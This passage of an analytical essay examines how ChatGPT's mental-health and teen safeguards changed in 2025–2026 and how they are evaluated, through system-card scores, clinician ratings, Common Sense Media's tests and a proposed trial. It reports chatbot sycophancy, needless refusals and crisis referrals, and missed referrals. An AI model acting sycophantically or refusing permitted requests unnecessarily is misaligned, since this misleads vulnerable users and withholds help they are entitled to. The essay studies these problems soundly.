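Many of the changes since October 2025 affected ChatGPT's manner more than its rules, and some made it stricter.

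| Date | Change | Effect on restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Users can select a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" | Changes the tone only |
| December 2025 | The router stops for free users and Go subscribers | Ends model switching on those plans, though OpenAI called the new default model safer |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer refusals and disclaimers | Loosens replies on sensitive topics |
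| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves its plan for adult content | Keeps the existing limits on erotica |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Tightens the rules for minors |
| October 2026 | The revised Model Spec warns against paternalism | Changes the guidance for every model |

The clearest relaxation came with GPT-5.3 Instant. Users had told OpenAI that the previous model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded "overly cautious or preachy", so the company cut unnecessary refusals and toned down moralising introductions. Removing a refusal that really was unnecessary doesn't reduce safety, but users' complaints don't show which refusals those were. In Zheng's experiment, people liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so a person who wanted dangerous information may call a justified refusal preachy too.

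Selectable personalities and a warmer default address a different complaint, that chatbots had become less friendly. In Cheng's first experiment, replies with the same content had the same effect on people's judgment whether they sounded warm and human-like or machine-like. So a company can, in principle, make a chatbot friendly again without making it agree with delusions, and making it colder would not by itself protect anyone.

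Cheng's team controlled tone and content separately, but warmth and agreement are harder to separate in practice because training a model for one trait can change others. Ibrahim and two colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. This matches the trade-off Anthropic described between warmth and resistance to sycophancy.

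Ibrahim and colleagues also doubt that letting users choose a chatbot's style protects them enough, because most people in their experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot. This result would apply to a setting that let users turn off disagreement, but it doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's "friendly" setting, which isn't necessarily sycophantic.

### The plan for adult content

Altman argued that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health risks and could now loosen the restrictions and "treat adult users like adults". From December 2025, this was to include erotica for age-verified adults. His argument reflects a respectable principle that we generally restrict everyone only when the danger is great or milder measures fail. Adults may buy whisky and read novels about suicide, for example, although both harm a few people. Far fewer than 1% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, so almost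 everyone a general restriction burdens is someone it cannot help.

The comparison with whisky is imperfect because a bottle doesn't adapt to the drinker. The principle also depends on the user's judgment, which mania and psychosis can impair, and it applies better to explicit stories than to attachment. Altman's promise involved both, since Fortune (2025) reported that the same update was meant to let ChatGPT behave "more like what people liked about 4o".

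The investor Mark Cuban objected that minors would get past the age check. He told Altman that parents and schools would block ChatGPT altogether rather than trust it, which would make the plan bad for business. His larger worry had little to do with erotica: he feared that children would form relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge.

Adler objected that OpenAI had not shown that the risks were under control. In 2021 his team discovered that a customer's text-based role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had become a source of sexual fantasies, some of them involving children. One analysis found explicit content in over 30% of players' conversations. OpenAI then banned erotic uses. According to Adler, the erotica itself was less of a concern than users' intense attachment to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems and which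 OpenAI lacked the means to manage.

Adler therefore asked OpenAI to prove its claim. The estimates of psychosis, mania and suicidal planning that the company published in October 2025 left out earlier rates, so readers could not see whether anything had improved. He proposed regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems, and thought laws might also be necessary.

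Adler's request is fair, though OpenAI had offered some evidence. It reported that its retrained model gave far fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. That result shows that the chatbot behaves better in difficult test conversations, but Adler wanted to know whether users were better off. Past rates wouldn't fully answer that question either. The share of users with signs of mania could fall because the safeguards work, because millions of new users ask only about homework, or because OpenAI changed its detector. Quarterly figures would help most if OpenAI kept its method constant and published the detector's error rates.

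OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisory board had unanimously opposed the plan, and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes that critics also feared the feature would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material. OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo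 para adultos*, 2026).

The desire for growth doesn't always determine what companies release. Erotica might well have attracted users, but even some investors opposed it. The outcome also suggests that opposition works best against a feature with a name and a launch date. A company can also increase users' attachment by making its default model slightly warmer, without having to announce the change as such.

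### Separating users by age

Restricting only minors affects far fewer people than restricting everyone, but the company has to know which users are minors. OpenAI's age prediction estimates this from signals such as a user's stated age, how long the account has existed and what times of day the user is active.

An early version of the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder. At that rate, about 12 million of the 100 million users under 18 each week would get the adult version. OpenAI can catch more of them by classifying doubtful accounts as minors, but then more adults get the teenage version. Suppose the system mistook 3% of 800 million adults, or 24 million people, for minors. If halving the number of missed minors to 6 million doubled that error rate, another 24 million adults would get the teenage version. These adult error rates are hypothetical,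 but there are so many more adults than minors that even a small error rate affects many of them. Applying the teenage rules to everyone would restrict all 800 million adults.

Adults whom OpenAI has misclassified as teenagers can verify their age and ask it to remove the teenage protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). This is a minor nuisance for most people, but the check can involve sending a selfie to an outside company, and people who confide in ChatGPT about a psychiatric illness have good reason not to attach their face to the account. They may be the least willing to verify their age, and would then keep restrictions meant for teenagers.

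Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically put accounts that seem to belong to minors into ChatGPT for Teens, which adds protections in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and explicit sexual content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot must also avoid romantic language, any suggestion that it has feelings, and anything that makes teenagers emotionally dependent on it. It also reminds them to take breaks, and parents can set hours when their children can't use it. How well this works is disputed, and in October the Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an unacceptable risk.

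Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, which took effect in November 2025, also depends on age checks, because a teenager who passes for an adult gets the adult version.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version shows OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful, and that the company chooses to leave adults exposed because the harms are profitable. The public record doesn't establish that motive, and some of the differences between the versions are easy to justify. Adults don't need reminders to do their own homework, and many would resent being unable to write a love scene.

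Elgan's case is stronger on emotional dependence. It is hard to think of an adult freedom that requires a chatbot to encourage dependence, and OpenAI's general rules also forbid undermining real relationships. The company could offer the stricter settings to any adult who wants them, which would restrict nobody against their will. This would mostly help people who recognise their own vulnerability, such as someone with bipolar disorder who turns the settings on while well. A man in the middle of a delusion would not choose them, and age prediction would not help him either, because it would correctly identify him as an adult.

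### What lawsuits and state laws still prevent

The lawsuits described at the beginning limit how far OpenAI can loosen its restrictions, even before a verdict. OpenAI reported that in February 2026, lawyers for the plaintiffs in California told the court they would file more cases. If courts grant the orders eight states requested in October, OpenAI may have to keep safeguards it would otherwise relax.

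The suits also make it risky to relax a safeguard. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite the Code Orange message and a change made a month later to argue that OpenAI knowingly sacrificed safety to increase use. Showing a helpline number unnecessarily carries less legal risk, since a novelist who gets one is unlikely to sue. Litigation can therefore make a company too cautious, much as its attention to user ratings can make its chatbot too agreeable.

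State laws set minimum safeguards. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, including a referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which could well include ChatGPT. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Under these laws, a company can make its chatbot as warm and informal as it likes, but it can't remove the crisis referral because users find it annoying.

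## How the safeguards are evaluated

A law can require a company to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but a phone number in a reply doesn't prove that the chatbot recognised the danger or helped the person. Companies and their critics mostly use four kinds of evidence to judge whether it did either.

| Evidence | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | A language model grades replies to difficult test conversations | How common such conversations are, and anything the grading rules leave out |
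| Clinician ratings | Psychiatrists, psychologists and doctors judge a sample of replies | Rare failures, since experts have time for only a small sample |
| Estimates from real traffic | Software searches users' chats for sensitive conversations and estimates how often the replies fall short | Conversations that the software fails to detect |
| Outside testing | Researchers or campaigners pose as users | How often real users run into the same failures |

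These methods all judge what the chatbot writes. To learn what happened to the user afterwards, somebody has to ask the user.

### OpenAI's results of October 2025

When OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it published the first three kinds of evidence for each of its main areas of concern. Its automated scores are compliance rates, the share of replies that a grader judged to follow the company's taxonomy fully. The other two measures count bad replies, so the table also lists failure rates, the share of replies that did not fully comply.

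| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliance, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Failure rate, August to October | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% | 50% to 3% |
| Fall in failures, automated scoring | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
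| Fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |

For psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell by 65 percentage points from 73%, a relative reduction of 89%. That is more than twice the improvement the clinicians saw.

OpenAI used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each automated test, so ChatGPT's failure rate in ordinary conversations with people who have delusions could be much lower than the 8% measured in testing.

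### Why the figures differ

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other measures compared it with the GPT-5 of August 2025. This difference clearly doesn't explain why the clinicians found a smaller improvement, because it should have made their figure larger. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October model then cut the remainder by 65%, it should have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39%. The percentages come from different tests, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate.

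Chance alone doesn't explain the gap between the 39% fall in undesired replies and the figures of 65% and 89%. The clinicians reviewed 677 replies on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 630 on suicide and 507 on emotional reliance. If half of the 677 came from each model, and half of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 39% fall would have a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 50%. That interval is wide enough for the differences between 39%, 52% and 42% to mean little, but it excludes 65% and 89%.

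The choice of conversations probably matters more. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to the system card addendum published with the results. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) Such tests are good at showing whether the company has fixed those mistakes, but they would mostly miss different weaknesses that the new model may have.

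The judges also differed. OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it, so the model has in effect been trained on the grading criteria. A psychiatrist may dislike a reply that meets all of these criteria, for instance because it is far too long for someone in a panic.

The estimates from real traffic are closest to what users experience, but they measure more than the effect of retraining. OpenAI observed the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm while it was rolling out other safeguards as well as the new model. The estimates also leave out conversations that the detection software misses. If a man calmly explains his delusion and the software classifies it as an ordinary chat about physics, a bad reply to him isn't counted before or after the update.

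### How far clinicians agree

When two of OpenAI's experts rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the subject. OpenAI calls this level of agreement fair. It is somewhat higher than the 58% expected if two people each approved 70% of replies at random (0.7² + 0.3²).

When experts agree on 74% of replies, a chatbot's compliance rate depends partly on who judges it. Suppose a psychiatrist approves 92 of 100 replies and a colleague disagrees with her about 26 of the 100. She rejected only 8, so at least 18 of the disagreements must be about replies she approved. The colleague therefore approves at most 82 replies (92 − 18 + 8), and perhaps as few as 66. Experts probably agree more often when most replies are good, so this example exaggerates the problem.

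Disagreement between experts can also make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose 40% of an old model's replies and 10% of a new model's are actually bad, a fall of 75%. If each expert misjudges 15% of replies at random, two experts will agree about 75% of the time, roughly as often as OpenAI's experts did. They will rate 43% of the old replies and 22% of the new ones as bad, a fall of only 49%. This could explain part of the gap between the clinicians and the automated grader.

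That calculation assumes that each reply has a correct rating. Some clinicians may think a chatbot should contradict a delusion at once, and others that it should explore the belief first. Averaging their ratings doesn't settle who is right. An automated grader applies the same rules every time, but it can be consistently wrong. OpenAI's October results don't report how often the grader agreed with the clinicians, a figure that would help readers decide how far to trust it.

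### The tests change too

Sixteen days later, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.1 and new scores for the older models. The table, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), gives the share of replies without forbidden content.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
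| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |

The August model scored 50.7% for emotional reliance in October and 68.8% in a later evaluation. The difference must come from the conversations, the grader or chance, and OpenAI had warned that these new tests might evolve. Scores are therefore comparable only within one table, and comparing figures from different system cards may suggest progress that did not occur.

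The safety router at first sent sensitive messages to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking. On the deliberately hard conversations in the table, that model did better than the default model of the time but still failed more than half of the mental health conversations. The retrained default did far better than either. The table doesn't include GPT-4o, the model that many users were being switched away from.

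OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant's scores as slightly worse than its predecessor's. The failure rate doubled for mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled for emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early measurements on live users suggested slightly better results for mental health and worse results for emotional reliance, but with little confidence in either.

OpenAI gives a sensible reason why prepared and live tests can conflict. The prepared tests are close to a worst case because they use very long conversations in which an older model has already replied badly. Live tests reflect real use, but they are fairly small and bad replies are rare, so the margins of error are wide.

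### Simulated users in 2026

With a fixed script, the user's next message can't change in response to what the chatbot writes. OpenAI now also uses a language model to play a difficult user who reacts to each reply, and grades every reply in the conversation. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the ChatGPT update of 6 August 2026, gives the share of replies that complied with the company's safety policies.

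| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

For self-harm, the failure rate tripled between June and August, from 3.3% to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model because an experiment with live users had shown no increase in undesired replies. It promised to investigate the discrepancy.

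It isn't clear that the live result should have been given more weight. Suppose 100,000 people had tried the new model for a week. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, about 150 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the share of those people who received a bad reply had tripled from 1% to 3%, the number would have risen from one or two to four or five, an increase that would be easy to miss. The card doesn't give the size of OpenAI's experiment, which may have been much larger.

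Scoring each reply separately can also make long conversations seem safer than they are. If failures were independent, a model that gets 90.1% of replies right would complete 35% of ten-reply conversations without a failure, compared with 71% for a model that gets 96.7% right. The actual percentages would probably be higher, because one bad reply tends to lead to another, which concentrates failures in fewer conversations. A company could instead publish the share of conversations that contain at least one failure.

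According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in all of the company's safety tests. These included conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also ran the self-harm tests with its safety summaries.

### Companies write the standard they are judged by

OpenAI writes the rules, selects the conversations, chooses the automated grader and decides which results to publish. This is defensible, since only the company can search its own traffic for cases its models get wrong, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. It has also published unfavorable results, such as the declines in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6.

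But a company that defines success can define it narrowly. OpenAI's October announcement described the scores of 92% and 97% as compliance with "desired behaviors". The addendum gives 92.6% and 97.6% for what appear to be the same tests, but these measure whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policies disallow. A dull, evasive reply to a grieving widow may contain nothing disallowed and still be undesirable.

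Graders who follow the rules can also count a response as a success when it leaves the user worse off. A grader applying the 2025 Model Spec would give full marks to a chatbot that didn't help with the flights to Iceland, even if the sleepless user were only a student with exams.

Outsiders have also proposed standards, including *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 43 studies published up to 2023. The checklist covers emergency safeguards and whether a chatbot explains its limits, is easy to use, adapts to different cultures and lets users control the conversation. When the researchers applied it to Woebot, a mental health chatbot, they found transparency and empathy hard to assess. For example, important information was available but deep in Woebot's website, so it was unclear how much credit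 Woebot deserved for transparency.

A checklist like this requires a company to do more than avoid forbidden content, but its scores are vaguer. It was also written for specialised products. A person who opens ChatGPT to plan a holiday and ends up talking about her divorce hasn't chosen a mental health service, and she may not want one.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

The largest outside test of the newest safeguards covers only teenagers' accounts. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the product launched on 18 August 2026 and half after. The clearest comparison uses 390 mental health prompts, which they ran in both periods on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these prompts warranted a crisis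 resource.

| The reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

Common Sense Media's main complaint, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 74% referral rate. The rate was only three points better before the launch, a difference that could easily be chance with 201 prompts. The drop in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance. It was concentrated in a few subjects, with the share of replies containing a hotline falling from 63% to 3% on depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis. On suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to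 77%, though 88% of those replies contained some resource both times.

After the launch, 26% of replies were counted as missed referrals because they contained no resource, but only 6% of replies failed to suggest a trusted adult. At least three-quarters of the missed referrals therefore included advice to talk to an adult. That is good advice for many 13-year-olds, but not for someone like Amara, a character the testers played, whose father is abusive.

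ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but afterwards only 13% did. When Nepal's team tested ChatGPT's default model outside the app that same September, it asked about safety in nearly every reply to a user who had refused a referral. Both results may be correct, but a parent who read only Nepal's would expect far more questions than the teenagers' version asked.

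Some failures would be hard to catch by scoring single replies. A tester described voices, secret messages and three days without sleep, then told ChatGPT it was a joke and asked it to forget everything. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, though it suggested talking to an adult.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the study period. Both this and Common Sense Media's finding can be true. Common Sense Media sent the same prompts twice, while OpenAI's data cover all its teenage users, so OpenAI's count could have risen because more teenagers asked about suicide, perhaps as the school year began. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to publish how many conversations warranted a hotline as well as how many hotlines it displayed.

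OpenAI disputes that the parental alerts failed on new accounts. On accounts with weeks of history, the alerts worked to some extent. Before the launch, two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, two arrived within an hour.

Another weakness of the comparison over time is that OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, in the middle of the first test period, so the changes can't be credited to the teenage settings alone. Common Sense Media acknowledges that changes to the model could have affected its results. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed, which matters much more for judging a reply's quality than for checking whether it contains a phone number.

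Common Sense Media is not a neutral tester, because it campaigns for stricter protection of children and wrote its own standard, including a 95% threshold for the most serious harms. But it let OpenAI check a draft for errors, and its finding that ChatGPT generally refused to explain methods of suicide or self-harm agrees with OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm for users under 18. OpenAI mainly scores whether replies avoid prohibited content, while Common Sense Media mainly scores whether they include what they should, so the same product can do well on OpenAI's test and badly on Common Sense Media's.

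Outside tests can cover several companies' chatbots, which a company's own tests seldom do. In an assessment with a Stanford laboratory, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other conditions common among young people. Transluce's simulations, mentioned earlier, suggest the same pattern.

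### What the tests mostly leave out

Few of these tests count an unnecessary referral or a diluted answer as a failure. OpenAI does check whether its models refuse legitimate requests on sensitive or easily misread topics. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats, and that it also handles harmful requests more safely. But the check covers sensitive topics in general, so a model could improve on it by answering more questions about medicines or crime while still referring users to a helpline whenever they mention grief.

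Experts in Common Sense Media's study judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in 27 cases. The testers worry that teenagers who keep seeing needless referrals will stop reading them. However, their measure of "any resource" included general medical resources as well as hotlines. If the ADHD count did too, some of the 27 replies may only have suggested seeing a doctor about ADHD, which is sensible.

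A fuller test of over-refusal could use pairs of messages that contain the same alarming words in different contexts. "I've written the letters, it's tonight" might come from someone who has written suicide notes, or from a teacher about to send out exam results. "I want to be with Dad again" might come from a bereaved daughter planning suicide, or from a woman who has booked a train home to see her father. For the harmless message, the grader would check whether the chatbot gave the help the user wanted and whether any warning got in the way. Including both messages would expose a model that never refers anyone for help, because it would pass on the harmless messages but fail on the others.

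The quality of the help is harder to score than its safety. OpenAI tests its models' answers to health questions with HealthBench, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 out of 100, up from 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria even if it is less useful. HealthBench covers health broadly, so the 3.6-point rise doesn't establish that ChatGPT has become better at supporting someone whose husband has just left her.

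Tom Siegel, who runs Common Sense Media's institute, said that the substance of ChatGPT's answers in crises had generally improved, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). His team found that the answers were about half as long as before but harder to read, with the average rising from roughly an eighth-grade level to a tenth-grade one. A 13-year-old who has been making herself vomit needs to understand the risk to her heart, but ChatGPT may explain it using words like "electrolytes".

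Few studies measure whether people still trust the chatbot after it has intervened. Ratings collected immediately afterward are a poor substitute because people can change their minds. One man in the interviews described earlier was furious about a referral and later grateful for it. Chatbots can also request ratings at very bad times. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a tester posing as a teenage girl had described hearing voices and going four days without sleep when ChatGPT asked which of two replies she preferred. A company that trains on such answers would be learning from people whose judgment is impaired.

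Later wellbeing is the outcome that matters most. The longer studies described above measured it, but they varied how flattering the chatbot was or whether people used one at all. They didn't compare people who had encountered a safeguard with similar people who hadn't.

### Two hypothetical models

The missing measurements matter because two tests can rank the same chatbots in opposite orders. In an example with invented figures, two models handle the same 10,000 conversations, each with a different user. Model A misses 20% of crises and wrongly restricts 1% of ordinary users. Model B is more cautious, missing 5% of crises but wrongly restricting 5% of ordinary users.

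If 100 of 10,000 conversations (1%) are crises, safeguard A misses 20 of them and restricts 99 ordinary users by mistake, while safeguard B misses 5 and restricts 495. B catches 15 more crises but mistakenly restricts 396 more users, or about 26 for each additional crisis caught. B is therefore the better choice if a missed crisis is more than about 26 times as bad as a mistaken restriction.

| Share of conversations that are crises | Model A: missed / wrongly restricted | Model B: missed / wrongly restricted | B is better if a missed crisis is worse than |
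|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 3 / about 100 | 0.75 on average / about 499 | about 178 mistaken restrictions |
| 1% | 20 / 99 | 5 / 495 | about 26 mistaken restrictions |
| 10% | 200 / 90 | 50 / 450 | 2.4 mistaken restrictions |

If *p* is the share of users in crisis, the break-even weight is (1 − *p*)/*p* × 0.04/0.15, where 0.04 is the extra share of ordinary users that B restricts and 0.15 is the extra share of crises that it catches. The weight rises steeply as crises become rarer. The first row sets *p* to OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

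B always scores higher on a test that consists only of crises, because the test includes no one B could wrongly restrict. A would score higher in a survey of satisfaction among ordinary users. Someone who considers one missed crisis as bad as 100 mistaken restrictions should choose A in the first row of the table and B in the other two. So a model that is right for a crisis charity's website, where many visitors are in danger, could be wrong for a general chatbot.

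Most people in crisis survive, and a good reply prevents harm in only some of the other cases, so a missed crisis should count for less than a death. Many people will feel that no number of mistaken restrictions could outweigh a death, but suppose a death is as bad as a million of them. If catching a crisis averts a death once in 1,000 times, a missed crisis is as bad as 1,000 mistaken restrictions, and B is better in every row. If it does so once in 100,000 times, a missed crisis is as bad as only 10, and B is better only where crises are common. Nobody knows the real rate for any chatbot.

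Mistaken restrictions also range from a harmless banner to an alert sent to a relative, so a company can make B more attractive by making its mistakes less harmful, without improving its detector.

### A trial of safety and usefulness together

A trial could compare two reasonable ways of answering ambiguous messages, since it would be wrong to withhold crisis referrals from half of the people in danger. If a woman wrote that some nights she didn't see the point of anything, one version of the chatbot would give her a helpline at once. The other would help with whatever she had asked, ask her one direct question about suicide, and refer her if the answer was worrying. Both versions would immediately refer anyone who described an explicit plan.

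The trial might run like this:

1. Adults agree in advance to take part and to answer questions later. They can't sensibly give consent in the middle of a crisis.
2. Software assigns each person to one version at random the first time they send an ambiguous message.
3. Clinicians who don't know which version the person had read the whole conversation, and judge whether there was a real danger and whether the chatbot responded to it. Two of them read each conversation, and the researchers publish how often they agreed.
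4. A day later the person says whether they got the help they wanted and whether they felt misjudged.
5. After one week and again after three months, they report how far they trust the chatbot, what they would still tell it, how they are, and whether they have talked to a friend, a relative or a professional.

Before the trial, the researchers would set how much worse the questioning version could do in real crises and still count as safe. If the limit were 5 percentage points and each version missed about 10% of crises, they would need around 450 real crises in each group. If one ambiguous message in 20 came from someone in real danger, each group would need about 9,000 people. Most universities could not recruit that many, but OpenAI easily could. The company would have to supply the software and the conversations, while independent researchers should choose the measures, hold the data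 and publish the result whatever it is. They should also be able to stop the trial early if one group fares clearly worse.

The researchers would also need to read a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag, to learn about the people it misses. People who agree to have their chats read may differ from those who refuse, particularly if those who refuse have more to hide. A trial of 18,000 people is too small to detect a difference in suicides, so it would have to rely on suicide attempts, hospital visits and what participants are willing to report.
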